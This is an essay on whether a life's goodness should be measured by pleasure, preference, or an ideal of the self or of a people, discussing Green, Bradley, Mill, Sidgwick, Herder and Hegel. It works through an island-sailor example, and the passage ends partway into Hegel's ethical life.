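# Ideals of the Self and of a People as Standards of the Good

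## What does it mean to measure a life by an ideal?

An ideal of the self is a conception of the person one could and should become. Some philosophers hold that a life is good so far as it realizes this ideal, and that the pleasure it contains is at most a part of its goodness. T. H. Green, the leading British idealist of the nineteenth century, held such a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* reports that he identified the human good with self-realization. Others take the ideal from a people's picture of itself and of the kind of person it admires, a step that historians usually trace to the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. These ideals now matter in practice too, because some AI systems infer what people value from their choices, statements or deliberation (known as value learning), and people hold many of their values as members of some group.

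### Pleasure, preference and perfection

The dispute is about what philosophers call well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but whether it was good for the giver is still an open question.

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. On this view, how well a life goes depends on its balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, thought that duration and intensity determine how much each experience adds. It follows that a barely conscious oyster with one faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human being who lived to eighty. Some hedonists accept this conclusion. The better-known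 objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she liked for the rest of her life without her knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine gives them only the feeling of it. According to the encyclopedia's entry, hedonists' strongest reply is that hedonism may be able to justify the common-sense belief that novels and friendships matter in themselves, since people who hold it probably get more pleasure from both.

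Preference satisfaction is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants from a machine that makes her believe she has written one. Economists adopted the view because choices can reveal preferences, whereas pleasures are hard to measure. Its defenders have had to refine it several times. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, a very strong desire for more of itself, which the user can always satisfy. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, one would have reason to start taking the drug. To avoid this result, defenders give priority to preferences about the shape of one's life as a whole. But a young monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may prefer to stay because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like.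 To handle such cases, defenders appeal to what a person would want if she were fully informed.

Perfectionism is the family of views on which the good is the development of human excellence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists deny that a thing is good because someone wants or enjoys it. One branch, which goes back to Aristotle, derives the excellences from human nature, so that developing reason is good because reason is essential to human beings. Another branch names the best things in life directly and must then explain why those things and not others are best. Neither branch need hold that one life is best for everybody, since people differ in talent and temperament, and some do well to concentrate on art and others on athletics. The entry also distinguishes an excellent life from a life high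 in well-being, because excellence may require sacrifices for other people. A people that admires those who make such sacrifices can easily overlook this distinction.

Measuring a life by an ideal of the self is a narrower form of perfectionism. By this measure, becoming the particular sort of person the ideal describes, such as a scrupulous judge or a generous friend, is what makes a life go well.

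### The ideal self and the idealized self

It is easy to confuse this portrait with what philosophers call an idealized self, and the two can point in opposite directions.

In *Personal Ideals as Metaphors*, Riggle argues that to have an ideal is to think of oneself, aspirationally, as a certain kind of person while believing, more or less firmly, that one is not yet that person. His example is an art student who whispers to herself that she is an artist and carries on. Her ideal must differ from who she is now, or she would have nothing to aim at, but it must be close enough that she can see a path to it. Velleman (2002), whose account Riggle wants to improve on, argues that emulating an ideal is often rational but can lead people to do irrational things. On Riggle's reading of Velleman, the student pretends that she is already an artist, and to pretend well she must put out of mind commitments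 she really has.

Both philosophers explain how ideals move people. Riggle suspects that a person can have an ideal without thinking she should live up to it. He points out that she may think she should be meek and kind, yet be drawn to irreverence. But an ideal can serve as the measure of her life only if she thinks she should live up to it. Otherwise, we couldn't tell whether to measure her life by meekness and kindness or by irreverence.

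An idealized self is the same person without her ignorance and errors of reasoning. Peter Railton gave the best-known construction in "Moral Realism" (1986), in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. The result is A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want or seek if he were in A's condition, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A may badly need a teacher, while A+ knows everything and has no use for one.

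A+ is therefore A's adviser, and A need not want to become him. A+ may well advise A to stay much as he is. Norlin (1995), in a review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, calls this figure the "Ideal Advisor" and reports one of Rosati's premises against it, that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu sets out the part of Rosati's objection that directly concerns ideals. Rosati argues that full-information accounts cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current system of motives, and she may hold an ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu replies by treating personal ideals as part of the system of motives. That seems fair for an ideal the person already holds, but it does not help with one she does not hold, and often some members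 of a people do not hold its ideal.

### A people's picture of itself

People seldom invent their ideals alone. The art student, for example, did not make up the figure of the artist by herself. *Motivation by Ideal. A reaction to J.David Velleman* (2004) argues that moral ideals have a social dimension. Claiming that a whole people holds an ideal goes much further.

A people is a group that shares institutions, a history and a sense of belonging together. It is more than a crowd at a bus stop but needs less organization than a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes Michael McDonald's view that individuals make up a group, for moral purposes, through a shared understanding that they are bound to one another. A common language or history may promote that understanding but cannot replace it. A people need not have a state. The entry notes that people still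 think of the Kurds, who have had no state, and the Poles, who lost political independence for significant periods, each as a single nation that lasts across generations.

A people's self-conception is what its members jointly take their people to be and to stand for, as distinct from what the people is actually like. It usually includes a national type, the kind of personal character the people holds up as its own.

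A people's self-conception differs from its average character. McTaggart (1908) observes in *The Individualism of Value* that one town can be more drunken than another although no town can get drunk; the remark means only that its inhabitants drink more, in total or on average. A patient observer could establish this kind of fact without asking anybody what the town stands for, and a drunken town may still pride itself on its sobriety. The self-conception is not found in the laws either. Much of any legal code deals with matters such as drains and probate, which nobody regards as part of who they are, and a people may keep a law of which it is ashamed. Officials can flatter or misjudge the people in whose name they write, so government statements can also differ from the self-conception, though the frequent use of "we" makes them seem closer to it. Poles under foreign rule lived with laws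 and proclamations that were not their own, but they still had a picture of themselves.

Even if a people has an ideal, it may not have a good of its own beyond the good of its members. Value individualism holds that whatever is good is good because of what it is for, of or in individual persons. In McTaggart's strict version, only conscious beings and their states are good in themselves, though he admits that he cannot prove this. If A loves B, A's loving is good, and perhaps B's being loved is good too, but the relation between them is not a further good, because it is not a conscious state of anyone. For McTaggart, society is therefore only a means. A person may sometimes have to sacrifice himself for it, but only because other individuals gain more than he loses. McTaggart thinks this applies whether the good is self-realization or pleasure. He can still count patriotism as a good, as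 long as the good lies in the patriot.

The opposite view is value-collectivism, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on group rights takes from Miodrag Jovanović. He holds that collective entities can have value that does not depend on what they contribute to their members' well-being. The existence of shared goods does not show whether he or McTaggart is right. Nobody can have a common culture alone, but the interests it serves may still be those of the individuals who share it.

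### Three claims about a people's ideal

Value individualism concerns where value is to be found. It leaves open how much authority a people's ideal has over what is good for the members, and on that there are three positions, each stronger than the one before:

- The evidence claim: a people's ideal is evidence of what is good, and can be wrong.
- The membership claim: a people's ideal partly settles what is good for those who live by it, within limits it does not set.
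- The source claim: a people's ideal makes things good for its members, and no further standard can correct it.

On the evidence claim, the members of a people admire courage because it is good, if they have judged well, whereas on the source claim, courage is good for them because they admire it. *On the limits of idealized values* draws a similar distinction for individuals, between a fully informed self that merely recognizes an existing value and one whose attitudes make the thing valuable for that person.

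Explaining value by attitudes in this way raises an old difficulty. Aristotle wrote that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire", and the encyclopedia's entry on well-being uses the line against preference theories: people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, not the other way around. Similarly, a people that admires courage does not usually suppose that its admiration makes courage good. Its members could be wrong about the basis of their own ideal, so this does not refute the view that value comes from attitudes, but it does mean that people rarely understand their own ideals that way.

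### A bookkeeper among sailors

Imagine an island people who prize seafaring. Their songs are about voyages, their heroes are captains, and they describe themselves as sailors, although most of them farm. One of them can handle a boat well enough but would rather stay ashore and keep accounts, for which he has a talent.

A hedonist compares the two lives by how they feel. If the man would be seasick and bored afloat and is content with his ledgers, he is better off ashore. The islanders' ideal matters only as a cause of feelings. Their scorn might make him so wretched ashore that he would be better off at sea, but if they stopped sneering, he would no longer have that reason to go.

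According to the preference-satisfaction view, the islander should keep accounts because that is what he wants. But he may also want to be someone his people respect, and that preference could outweigh the other if it concerns his life as a whole. Or, like the monk, he may know only one kind of life, having never been past the reef. On the informed version of the view, what counts is what he would want if he fully knew both lives. If he would still choose the ledgers, keeping accounts is best for him, even if his neighbours find the choice odd. John Rawls gives a harder case of the same kind, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. The other islanders' desire for him to sail does nothing for his well-being unless he wants to sail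 too.

Someone who accepts the evidence claim will tell him to take the ideal seriously. Generations of islanders have had every chance to learn what the sea does for a person, so their esteem for sailing is some reason to suspect that he is missing something, perhaps courage or the trust of a crew. But they may prize sailing only because the soil was once poor, and he has evidence they lack about what he himself is like. If bookkeeping develops his powers as fully as seamanship would, his life ashore is just as good, and the islanders are wrong about him.

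On the membership claim, much depends on whether he lives by the ideal. Suppose he does. He knows the songs, is proud of the fleet and judges himself by the captains. Then going to sea would give him a good that a hired foreigner could not get from the same work, and by staying ashore he loses more than his neighbours' good opinion. But the ideal settles only part of the question. His gift for figures also counts, and might even give him a place within the ideal as the man who keeps the fleet solvent. There are also limits that the islanders do not set, since their applause could not make it good for him to drown in a rotten boat. If he has never cared for any of it, the answer is much less clear, and a defender of the membership claim needs to explain when a person born into a people no longer lives by its ideal.

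The source claim has the harshest result. If the ideal ranks the sailor's life above the clerk's, the man's life ashore is worse for him, and his contentment, his preference and the excellence of his mind count against this only so far as the ideal gives them weight. He can argue that the others have misread their ideal or that he is no longer one of them, but not that the ideal is mistaken. If the islanders came to prize arithmetic instead, his ledgers would become good for him, though neither he nor the ledgers had changed. If they came to prize counting blades of grass, that would be the best life for every one of them, even those who, unlike Rawls's mathematician, had no wish to do it.

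A value-collectivist could add to these verdicts that if too few islanders go to sea, the seafaring people may come to an end, and that this might be a loss even if no islander were worse off. McTaggart would ask which islanders lose by it, and how much.

Whether the islanders may put the man on a boat is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and that one can combine a highly élitist conception of the good life with a strict liberal ban on paternalistic interference. An islander who fully accepted the source claim could think the bookkeeper's life a poor one and still leave him alone.

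## Why did Green and Bradley put self-realization in the place of pleasure?

Many hedonists have thought that pleasure is the only thing anyone ever wants, so that even the islander who asks to be left with his ledgers really wants the enjoyment they bring. Green thought this was a mistake, and much of his ethics grew out of correcting it. In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, published in 1883, the year after his death, he argues that whoever wills anything is trying to satisfy himself, that no series of pleasures can satisfy him, and that only the fulfillment of his capacities could. The philosopher F. H. Bradley, whose brother A. C. Bradley edited Green's book, had made a parallel case against pleasure in *Ethical Studies* (1876).

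### Identifying with a desire

Green imagines a man who wants revenge for an insult, has some bodily want, feels that duty requires something else, and fears what will happen if he takes revenge or does his duty. While he is undecided, Green thinks, all four motives act on him but are in a way external to him. He wills when he identifies himself with one of them and takes its object as his good for the time being. This identification is already a moral act, even if an accident then stops him from carrying it out.

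The same is true of people who act on impulse or from habit, without weighing anything. Green's evidence is the way they excuse themselves afterwards. A man who pleads that the temptation was strong admits that he is distinct from the temptation and that he was the one who acted. If he had been a mere instrument, he would explain what happened without making excuses. Esau was hungry when he sold his birthright for a meal. Green takes his motive to have been his idea of himself as finding his good in eating, not hunger alone, since otherwise Esau would not have held himself responsible.

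Every act of will therefore aims at what Green calls self-satisfaction. He means that a person looks for his own good in whatever he pursues, and he does not use the term for any feeling. He admits that this account is purely formal, since it fits a drunkard as well as a missionary. To tell a good will from a bad one, we have to look at what each aims at.

Green says that it is superfluous to add "to himself" when a man acts for something he conceives as good, but a conception of the good can be mine without being a conception of *my* good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Green raises this objection and suggests a reply on his behalf: when someone adopts an end and arranges her plans and feelings around it, the end becomes part of her own good. If she chooses to become a parent, for example, how well her children do affects how well her own life goes. This is plausible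 for parents, but much less so for a man who posts a lost wallet back to a stranger and never thinks of it again. He identified himself with the act, in Green's sense, but it would be odd to say that his life goes worse if the wallet is stolen a year later. Green's account of willing seems right about responsibility, but it gives him a theory of well-being only for the ends around which people build their lives.

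### The pleasure of success

Green needs to show that people want different things, rather than wanting only pleasure and getting it from different sources. If all desire were for pleasure, good and bad desires would be alike to the person who has them and would differ only in their effects. Mill accepted something close to this, holding that a motive that doesn't change the act doesn't change its morality, though it greatly affects what we think of the agent. Green replies that we seem to know that the desires we respect in ourselves differ, as desires, from those we despise.

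According to Green, people seem always to want pleasure because a person who gets what he wants is usually pleased, and it is easy to mistake this pleasure for the thing he wanted. But he feels the pleasure only because he already wanted something else. The pleasure of satisfying hunger, for example, can't be what makes people hungry. Joseph Butler and others had made this point in the eighteenth century, against philosophers who said that benevolent people are really after their own enjoyment. Green applies it to vice too. Iago ruins Othello because he wants to see him brought down, not for the pleasure he will feel afterwards. He could not enjoy the sight unless he wanted it for itself.

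People can come to want the pleasure as well. A climber who remembers her last summit may set out partly to have that feeling again. Green accepts this, but he thinks she will get the feeling only if she still cares about summits. Someone who cares only about the feeling has destroyed the interest that produced it. Green thinks this is why pleasure-seekers are restless, and why people say that the way to get pleasure is not to look for it.

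Green objects that a hedonist argues in a circle if he insists that a man who accepts a life of suffering for his mission must expect more pleasure from it than from comfort. The hedonist assumes that people always choose the greater expected pleasure, then judges which pleasure they expected to be greater by what they chose.

This argument is convincing against psychological hedonism, the claim that people desire only pleasure. Green can grant that people sometimes desire pleasure, and he does: a voluptuary has ideas of particular pleasures and seeks his satisfaction in them. But the argument does not refute hedonism as a view about what is good. Someone could want many things for their own sake and still be better off only to the extent that those things please him.

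### Mill on dignity

Mill held that some pleasures are better than others in kind, apart from their amount. His evidence was the preference of people who know both the pleasures of the intellect and those of the body. He said that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if persuaded that the fool was more satisfied with his lot. He attributed this refusal mainly to a sense of dignity.

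Green argues that if pleasure were the only good, the refusal would prove only that the intellectual life gives this particular person more pleasure. That person might still get no more pleasure from it than a healthy sensualist gets from food and drink, because he may have tried bodily pleasures without enjoying them as much as someone who makes them his main pursuit. To settle the matter, we would have to go back to Bentham's method and compare the pleasures by intensity, duration and so on. Dignity would then count only as one more pleasant feeling.

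If the intelligent man's motive is a desire for pleasure, he refuses to become a fool because he would miss the pleasure of being superior. Green finds this a poor account of the motive, and he adds that this pleasure wouldn't make the man happier than the fool, who has as good a chance of feeling superior by his own standards. Green thinks Mill is describing a desire to *be* worthy. Mill took it for a desire for pleasure because he counted anything a person can't be happy without as part of that person's happiness. A woman who cares about honesty will be miserable if she lies, so in this sense honesty is part of her happiness, but she need not be honest for the pleasure of it. Mill even says that people ought to desire virtue disinterestedly. He also says that money, power and fame, first wanted as means to pleasure, come to be wanted for themselves. Green answers that how a desire arose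 does not affect what it is a desire for now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls it disputable whether Mill was a psychological hedonist. If he was not, he can admit disinterested desires without much difficulty. The passage about dignity is harder for him to accommodate, since it suggests that people enjoy the higher activities because they think them valuable, rather than valuing them because they enjoy them. Mill could answer that the higher pleasures feel different, and that experienced people prefer this feeling. Green never quite rules that out. He assumes that if pleasure is the only good, a more valuable pleasure must be a greater one. But Mill's answer would not fit his own example. A man who refuses to become a contented fool is thinking about what he would be, so he is judging a life by an ideal of the self rather than comparing two feelings.

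### Adding pleasures up

Hedonists usually advise people to aim at the largest sum of pleasure, and so to give up a near pleasure if taking it would mean losing more pleasure later. Green argues that psychological hedonists, who hold that people desire only pleasant feelings they remember or imagine, cannot consistently give this advice. Each pleasure is over before the next begins, so nobody ever feels a sum of pleasures, which exists only in the thought of someone adding them up. Such a sum is therefore not itself a pleasure, and people who can desire only pleasures cannot desire it.

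Green allows that people can want a long series of enjoyments, but he argues that to want it a person must think of himself as someone who lasts through the series and is there to be satisfied at the end of each part. That thought is not an image of any pleasure, so the hedonist has to bring in a lasting self even to explain prudence about pleasure.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick could agree with all of this. He denied that all desire is for pleasure but held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Green was well aware of this denial, and names Sidgwick among the writers who had not mistakenly supposed that benevolent people want the pleasure of being benevolent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out, the argument about sums works only against someone who holds both that all desire is for pleasure and that only pleasure is good in itself. Sidgwick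 can say that it is reasonable to want the life that contains the most pleasure, even though nobody will feel all of it at once, just as people want to hear the whole of a symphony that they can't hear all at once.

To answer Sidgwick, an opponent of hedonism needs a claim about what is good, not just about what people want. F. H. Bradley had made one in "Pleasure for Pleasure's Sake", an essay in *Ethical Studies*. He argued that pleasures perish one by one and never add up to a whole that could satisfy a self. Green similarly argues that repeating a pleasure, even a million times, brings a person no nearer to being satisfied. Someone enjoying it for the thousandth time has no more of it than someone enjoying it for the first, and has less if novelty was part of the charm. Green therefore expects anyone who thinks calmly about his own good to look for something that will last as he does.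 His examples are the welfare of a family and the sanitation of a town, which remain after the work is done and can be added to.

This version does not depend on any theory of desire, so Sidgwick can't avoid it in the same way. But it assumes that something must last or accumulate to be good for a being who lasts, and it is hard to see why. Last summer's pleasures are over, but it will always be true that the life included them, and a hedonist assessing the whole life can count them. Green considers the objection that a man might want his pleasures in succession. He replies that such a man wants an unbroken enjoyable existence and is not interested in how many pleasures could be counted in it. Green is probably right, but an unbroken enjoyable existence is still a pleasant one, so a hedonist could accept it as the good.

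The demand for permanence is also a problem for Green's own view, since drains silt up and families die out. He admits that no life we can observe completely fulfills a person's capacities. If pleasure fails because it never finally satisfies anyone, self-realization seems to fail too. Green would say that a man who is developing his powers at least comes nearer to satisfaction, while a man who repeats a pleasure does not. But this reply requires a way to tell whether someone is getting nearer.

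According to the encyclopedia's entry, Green and Sidgwick really differ over whether a person's own states of consciousness are the only things that are desirable for her on reflection. Green thinks that her activities and her relations to others in her community are desirable too. Neither he nor Bradley can settle this by pointing out that pleasures pass. Nozick's experience machine is a better test, since it could supply uninterrupted enjoyment and its user would still have done nothing. Green's example of a man devoted to a town's sanitation can be adapted to the same purpose. Suppose he learns in old age that the drains never worked and that people went on dying as before. He would think he had failed, however much he had enjoyed believing otherwise. Sidgwick can say that this attitude is useful because it makes people work harder and so produces more pleasure in the long run. But then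 he has to say that the man is wrong to think he has lost something besides pleasure.

### Fulfilling a capacity

Green bases his positive view on his account of willing. Unlike a plant, which develops without knowing it, a human being can conceive of himself in a better state and try to reach it. Green calls the ability to conceive the better state reason, and the effort to reach it will. Both are also at work in vice, since only a being with a self to satisfy can make the mistake of seeking satisfaction in a life of pleasure. Animals are not voluptuaries, he says, because they just follow the images of pleasure that occur to them. The good man looks for satisfaction in becoming what he has it in him to be, and since he can find it nowhere else, the fulfillment of his capacities is his true good.

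Green starts close to the preference-satisfaction view. He defines the good in general as what satisfies some desire, and says that a thing is pleasant because it is good in this sense. But he becomes a perfectionist when he says that the value of a person's complete fulfillment does not depend on whether that person happens to desire it. Someone who does desire it does so because he sees that it is desirable. The demand to pursue it is therefore what Kant called a categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever one's inclinations.

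Green supports the step with a metaphysical claim that a divine mind, which already is everything human beings can become, is gradually reproducing itself in them. He says that this can't be proved in the ordinary sense, and that he accepts it because nothing else makes sense of knowledge and morality together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that one can understand and assess most of his ethics without this claim, as long as one grants that people are conscious of themselves and can step back from their desires. It also finds in Green an argument that needs no divine mind. A person is responsible for what he does because he can weigh his desires and act on reasons. If his good consists in exercising that same ability, then anyone who can ask for a reason to care about his good already has one.

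The argument from responsibility is attractive but proves too little. An embezzler may spend years weighing his desires and regulating his conduct by a plan, and Green insists that vice exercises reason as much as virtue does. Green must therefore say that the embezzler uses his capacity without fulfilling it, but the argument does not explain how using it differs from fulfilling it.

### The circle

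Green raised the objection that his own account of the good is circular. If someone asks what the unconditional good is, we can answer that it is the good will, or whatever the good will aims at. If they then ask what a good will is, we can only say that it is a will directed to the unconditional good. Saying that the good will obeys a universal law for its own sake does not help, because the law gets its authority from the same good.

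Hedonists avoid this trouble by defining the good as pleasure and a good will as one that tends to produce it. But Green objects that, on their view, a perfect human being or a perfect society would be valuable only as a means to feelings that good men, bad men and animals all have. He concludes that they have not defined a moral ideal, by which he means a type of character that is an end in itself. He adds that this does not necessarily make hedonism false.

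He also defends the circle. In self-realization the means and the end are the same thing at different stages, since a person comes to fulfill his capacities by exercising them while they are still imperfect. Nobody has seen complete fulfillment, so we can't describe it separately and then define the good will as whatever leads to it. We know it only through what people have achieved on the way, so any description of the goal has to draw on the description of the effort. Similarly, a violin student can tell that she is improving long before she can say what perfect playing would be. If pressed, she might say only that it would be more of what she is now beginning to do.

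This seems a good answer to the charge that the definition is empty, since people can use "better" sensibly without being able to define "best". But the violin student has a teacher, and other players to listen to. In Green's theory the corresponding guide is what human beings have already made of themselves, above all the duties that a society recognizes. He thinks that these duties bind a person even against his own pleasure, and give way only to a fuller attainment of the ideal from which they came. A custom is then something like evidence of human capacities, and it can be misleading. If the islanders recognize a duty to send every able-bodied boy to sea, that duty might reflect a discovery about what boys can become, or it might prevent them from becoming it. We can't tell until we know which capacities matter. Green sees that his doctrine might lead either to dead conformity to any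 code or to unlimited license for people who feel called to a higher law, and he puts off his reply to a later part of the book.

In practice, Green does criticize moral codes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, he credits the Greeks with the idea of a society of free persons, each responsible for his fellows, but faults them for confining it to select groups surrounded by slaves and aliens. He could not have derived this criticism from his circular definition of the ideal. It rests on the further claim that everybody's capacities count, which does more than anything in the definition to give the ideal definite content.

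### A good without competition

Green believes that nobody can fulfill himself alone. Even in the most primitive forms of human life, he says, a person has an interest in the good of certain other people, and cannot think of himself as better off without thinking of them as better off too. He refuses to explain this interest as a development of animal sympathy. An animal may suffer when another animal does, but a human being can also recognize the other as someone who says "I".

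Green also argues from the wish for a lasting good. A man knows that he will die, so he can think of his good as permanent only if he identifies himself with something that will survive him, such as a family, a nation or a church. Once he does, his good is no longer distinct from theirs. Green calls the distinction between benevolence and reasonable self-love, as separate principles of morality, "a fiction of philosophers". He thinks that hedonists need this distinction, because a desire for my own pleasure is always different from a desire for yours, and the two may conflict. But a man who wants a healthy town wants the same thing for himself and his neighbours. According to Green, the man's real aim is an improvement in the people, and their pleasure is a sign of it.

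Green goes further and holds that the true good leaves no room for conflict between people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives two reasons to doubt this. First, there may be no goods that one person can enjoy only if everyone else does too. Second, even if there are some, a person's good is unlikely to consist only of them. If her good is what she has reason to want in itself for her own sake, it will probably overlap with the good of others but not coincide with it.

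This doubt becomes sharper because Green describes the good in two ways. Sometimes he means goodness of will. He says that a man who loyally does the work nearest to him shares the goodness of one who devotes genius to bettering human life. One person's loyalty of this kind takes none from anyone else. But Green also means the fulfillment of human capacities generally, including those developed in knowledge and the arts, which require teachers, time and money. If a family can afford to educate only one of two gifted sisters, the sisters are in competition whether or not they want to be. The one who stays at home may be glad for the other, and this may even be part of her own good, but she still misses the education. Green himself says that personality cannot develop unless people have a recognized power to appropriate material things, and that what they appropriate will vary with talent and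 opportunity. He also accepts that the duties of each person's station limit his development, a theme Bradley had treated in "My Station and Its Duties".

The encyclopedia's entry reports that Sidgwick, in lectures on Green's ethics published in 1902, regarded Green principally as a Kantian. Goodness of will is the more Kantian of the two descriptions, and it is the one that supports the claim about competition. But if Green keeps to it, he gives up most of what made self-realization a rival to pleasure. The uneducated sister would lack nothing that mattered, as long as she did her duty. The circle would also be tighter, because the good will would aim at very little besides good will. If he keeps to the wider description, the good is worth wanting in all the ways he says it is, but people will sometimes have to compete for it, and he needs a principle for dividing it fairly.

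The argument from permanence gives a man a reason to identify himself with some group that will outlive him, but not with everybody. Families compete for places and nations for land, and a man who thinks of himself as living on in his nation may feel its quarrels more keenly than his own. Green has to rely on the principle he takes from Kant, that every person is an end in himself, to include foreigners in the common good. That principle would hold even for someone who did not care what survived him.

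## How does the ideal pass from a person to a people?

A man who thinks of himself as living on in his nation may still judge it by a standard he did not get from it. Herder, Hegel, Bradley and Nietzsche each held a version of the view that he gets his standard from his nation, much as he gets his language, and that his good therefore depends on what his people admire. Green agreed with much of what they said about how people become who they are, but he rejected that conclusion.

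### Each nation's center of happiness

A learned society had asked which people in history was the happiest. Herder, in *Another Philosophy of History for the Education of Mankind* (1774), replied that every people must have had its happiest moment, or else it was never a people. He thought that happiness consists in satisfying desires, achieving purposes and gently overcoming needs, and that land, time and place shape all three. It is therefore not, as the question implied, one fixed thing of which some peoples have more than others. A shepherd in the ancient Near East, a Greek runner and a Roman conqueror wanted different things. Each was happy because he had needed his flock, laurel wreath or captured standards, striven for them and finally got them, not because of the things themselves. Comparing their happiness is therefore futile. "Every nation has its center of happiness within itself",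 Herder concluded, as every ball has its center of gravity.

Herder says much the same about excellence. He thinks people develop only the abilities that their time, climate and needs give them occasion to use, so all human perfection belongs to a nation and an age and is, "examined most closely, individual". Virtues also come with faults. The Egyptians were loyal and calm, but also slavish and harsh to strangers, and Herder doubts that they could have had the virtues on such a scale without the faults. He even defends prejudice, which he thinks makes people happy in its time by turning them back to what they share.

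Herder's comparison with a ball fits his view in a way he does not mention. A ball's center of gravity depends on how its mass is distributed, and painting a spot somewhere else does not move it. If Herder is right, a nation's happiness similarly depends on what its members have come to need and want, so they could be wrong about it when they describe their ideal. Herder also has no reason to send the bookkeeper to sea, since the man grew up among sailors but never came to want what they want.

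### Was Herder a relativist?

If all comparison is futile, it seems that no people's values can be better than another's. The philosopher Sonia Sikka, whose 2011 book on Herder is subtitled *Enlightened Relativism*, reports that most people who call Herder a moral relativist mean it as a criticism, and sometimes also as a warning.

Michael Forster, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottfried von Herder*, thinks it is reasonable to call Herder's 1774 book relativist. He finds three ideas behind this relativism: morality is basically a matter of feeling rather than knowledge; moral feelings differ deeply between peoples, and one people sometimes praises what another condemns; and these feelings usually suit the society in which they arise. The Egyptians, for example, lived by farming and industry and prized diligence, while the Romans lived by war and prized courage and patriotism.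 Forster takes Herder to infer that nobody can justify ranking one morality above another.

The suitability of an ideal to a society does not support so strong a conclusion. If courage suited a society that lived by conquest, the Romans had a reason to be brave as long as they lived that way, but we can still ask whether they should have lived that way. Herder himself judged past societies. He writes that the Helots, the serfs who lived around the noble Spartans, were "treated inhumanly", and that the Roman general in his triumph was invisibly painted with blood.

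Forster discusses Herder's second thoughts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Johann Gottfried von Herder*. As early as 1774, Herder compared the succession of peoples to the ages of a man. A child, a youth and an old man each have their own kind of happiness, yet there is a progression from one to the next. Later, in his *Ideas for the Philosophy of History of Humanity*, he treated humanity, meaning decent regard for human beings, as a value that all peoples share and by which we can measure them. Forster thinks both arguments fail. He says we have nonmoral aims in mind when we call the ages of life equal, and moral aims when we see progress in them. He also denies that all peoples value humanity, since, as Nietzsche pointed out, Homer and his culture championed cruelty and strife.

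But Forster's distinction may help Herder more than Forster allows. Herder's famous sentence about centers concerns happiness, while he condemns Sparta for its cruelty. He can consistently hold that the Spartans had their own kind of happiness and that they had no right to treat the Helots as they did.

Forster also rejects unmodified relativism. Hardly anyone faced with a custom of burning widows alive could keep calling it simply a different code, and it would be harmful if they could. He suggests that we keep judging other peoples by our own values while admitting that those values are not universal. He takes this from Nietzsche's remark "My judgment is my judgment", and compares it to the way a parent can love her own child more than others without thinking the child is objectively better. The comparison does not fit the hard cases. A parent does not object when other parents prefer their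 own children, but someone who condemns widow-burning thinks the people who do it ought to stop.

Wildschut, in *Hieroglyphic Historicism*, denies that Herder was a relativist. He points to two theological works that Herder published in the same year, one of which argues that an original revelation from God pervades all of creation. On Wildschut's reading, Herder valued each age because he thought God was present in it, and he believed history has an order that God sees whole and human beings can only guess at. A critic of relativism will ask from what standpoint all cultures could be seen to have equal value. The historian Leopold Ranke, whom Wildschut discusses alongside Herder, answered that it was God's. Herder thought only that each culture has a value of its own, not that all are equal.

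Wildschut's best evidence is how Herder defends customs that shocked his contemporaries. Herder puts them in context, argues that some virtues could not exist without certain evils, and says that we know too little of God's plan to judge. The last two arguments excuse real evils, and a thorough relativist would not need them.

Forster and Wildschut disagree less than they seem to. Forster mainly asks whether human beings could justify a ranking of moralities, while Wildschut asks whether Herder thought there was any standpoint above those moralities. Herder could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Wildschut is convincing about what Herder believed in 1774, but a reader who doesn't share Herder's faith can't appeal to God's view of history and so still faces Forster's problem.

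Herder was a relativist about happiness, then, but not about everything. Even his respect for foreign ways depends on a fixed principle, which Forster calls pluralist cosmopolitanism. It holds that all human beings deserve equal moral respect although their values differ, and Forster says that it underlies Herder's opposition to colonialism. This puts Herder closest to the membership claim. What a people has come to want partly settles what is good for those who have grown up wanting it, but for Herder the Spartans' ideal does not settle how they may treat Helots. He also says that the good is dispersed over the earth because no one shape of mankind could contain it, which would make no sense if each people's ideal created its own good.

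### Ethical life and the duties of a station

Hegel, who owed much to Herder, asked how duties get their content. Kant had told people to act only on principles that they could will as laws for everyone. Hegel objected that this test alone can't establish any definite duties. It rules out theft only if we assume that there ought to be property, because a world without property involves no contradiction. He thought that the content comes from ethical life (*Sittlichkeit*), the customs and institutions of an actual people. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821) these are the family, the civil society in which people work and trade, and the state. Someone who wonders what he owes his children or his customers will find most of the answer in practices he already takes part in.

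In *Ethical Studies*, Bradley quotes an early essay in which Hegel says that nobody can work out a morality all his own, and that a moral person lives by the traditions of his country. Hegel also repeats a Pythagorean's advice to a father about his son's education: "make him the citizen of a people with good institutions".

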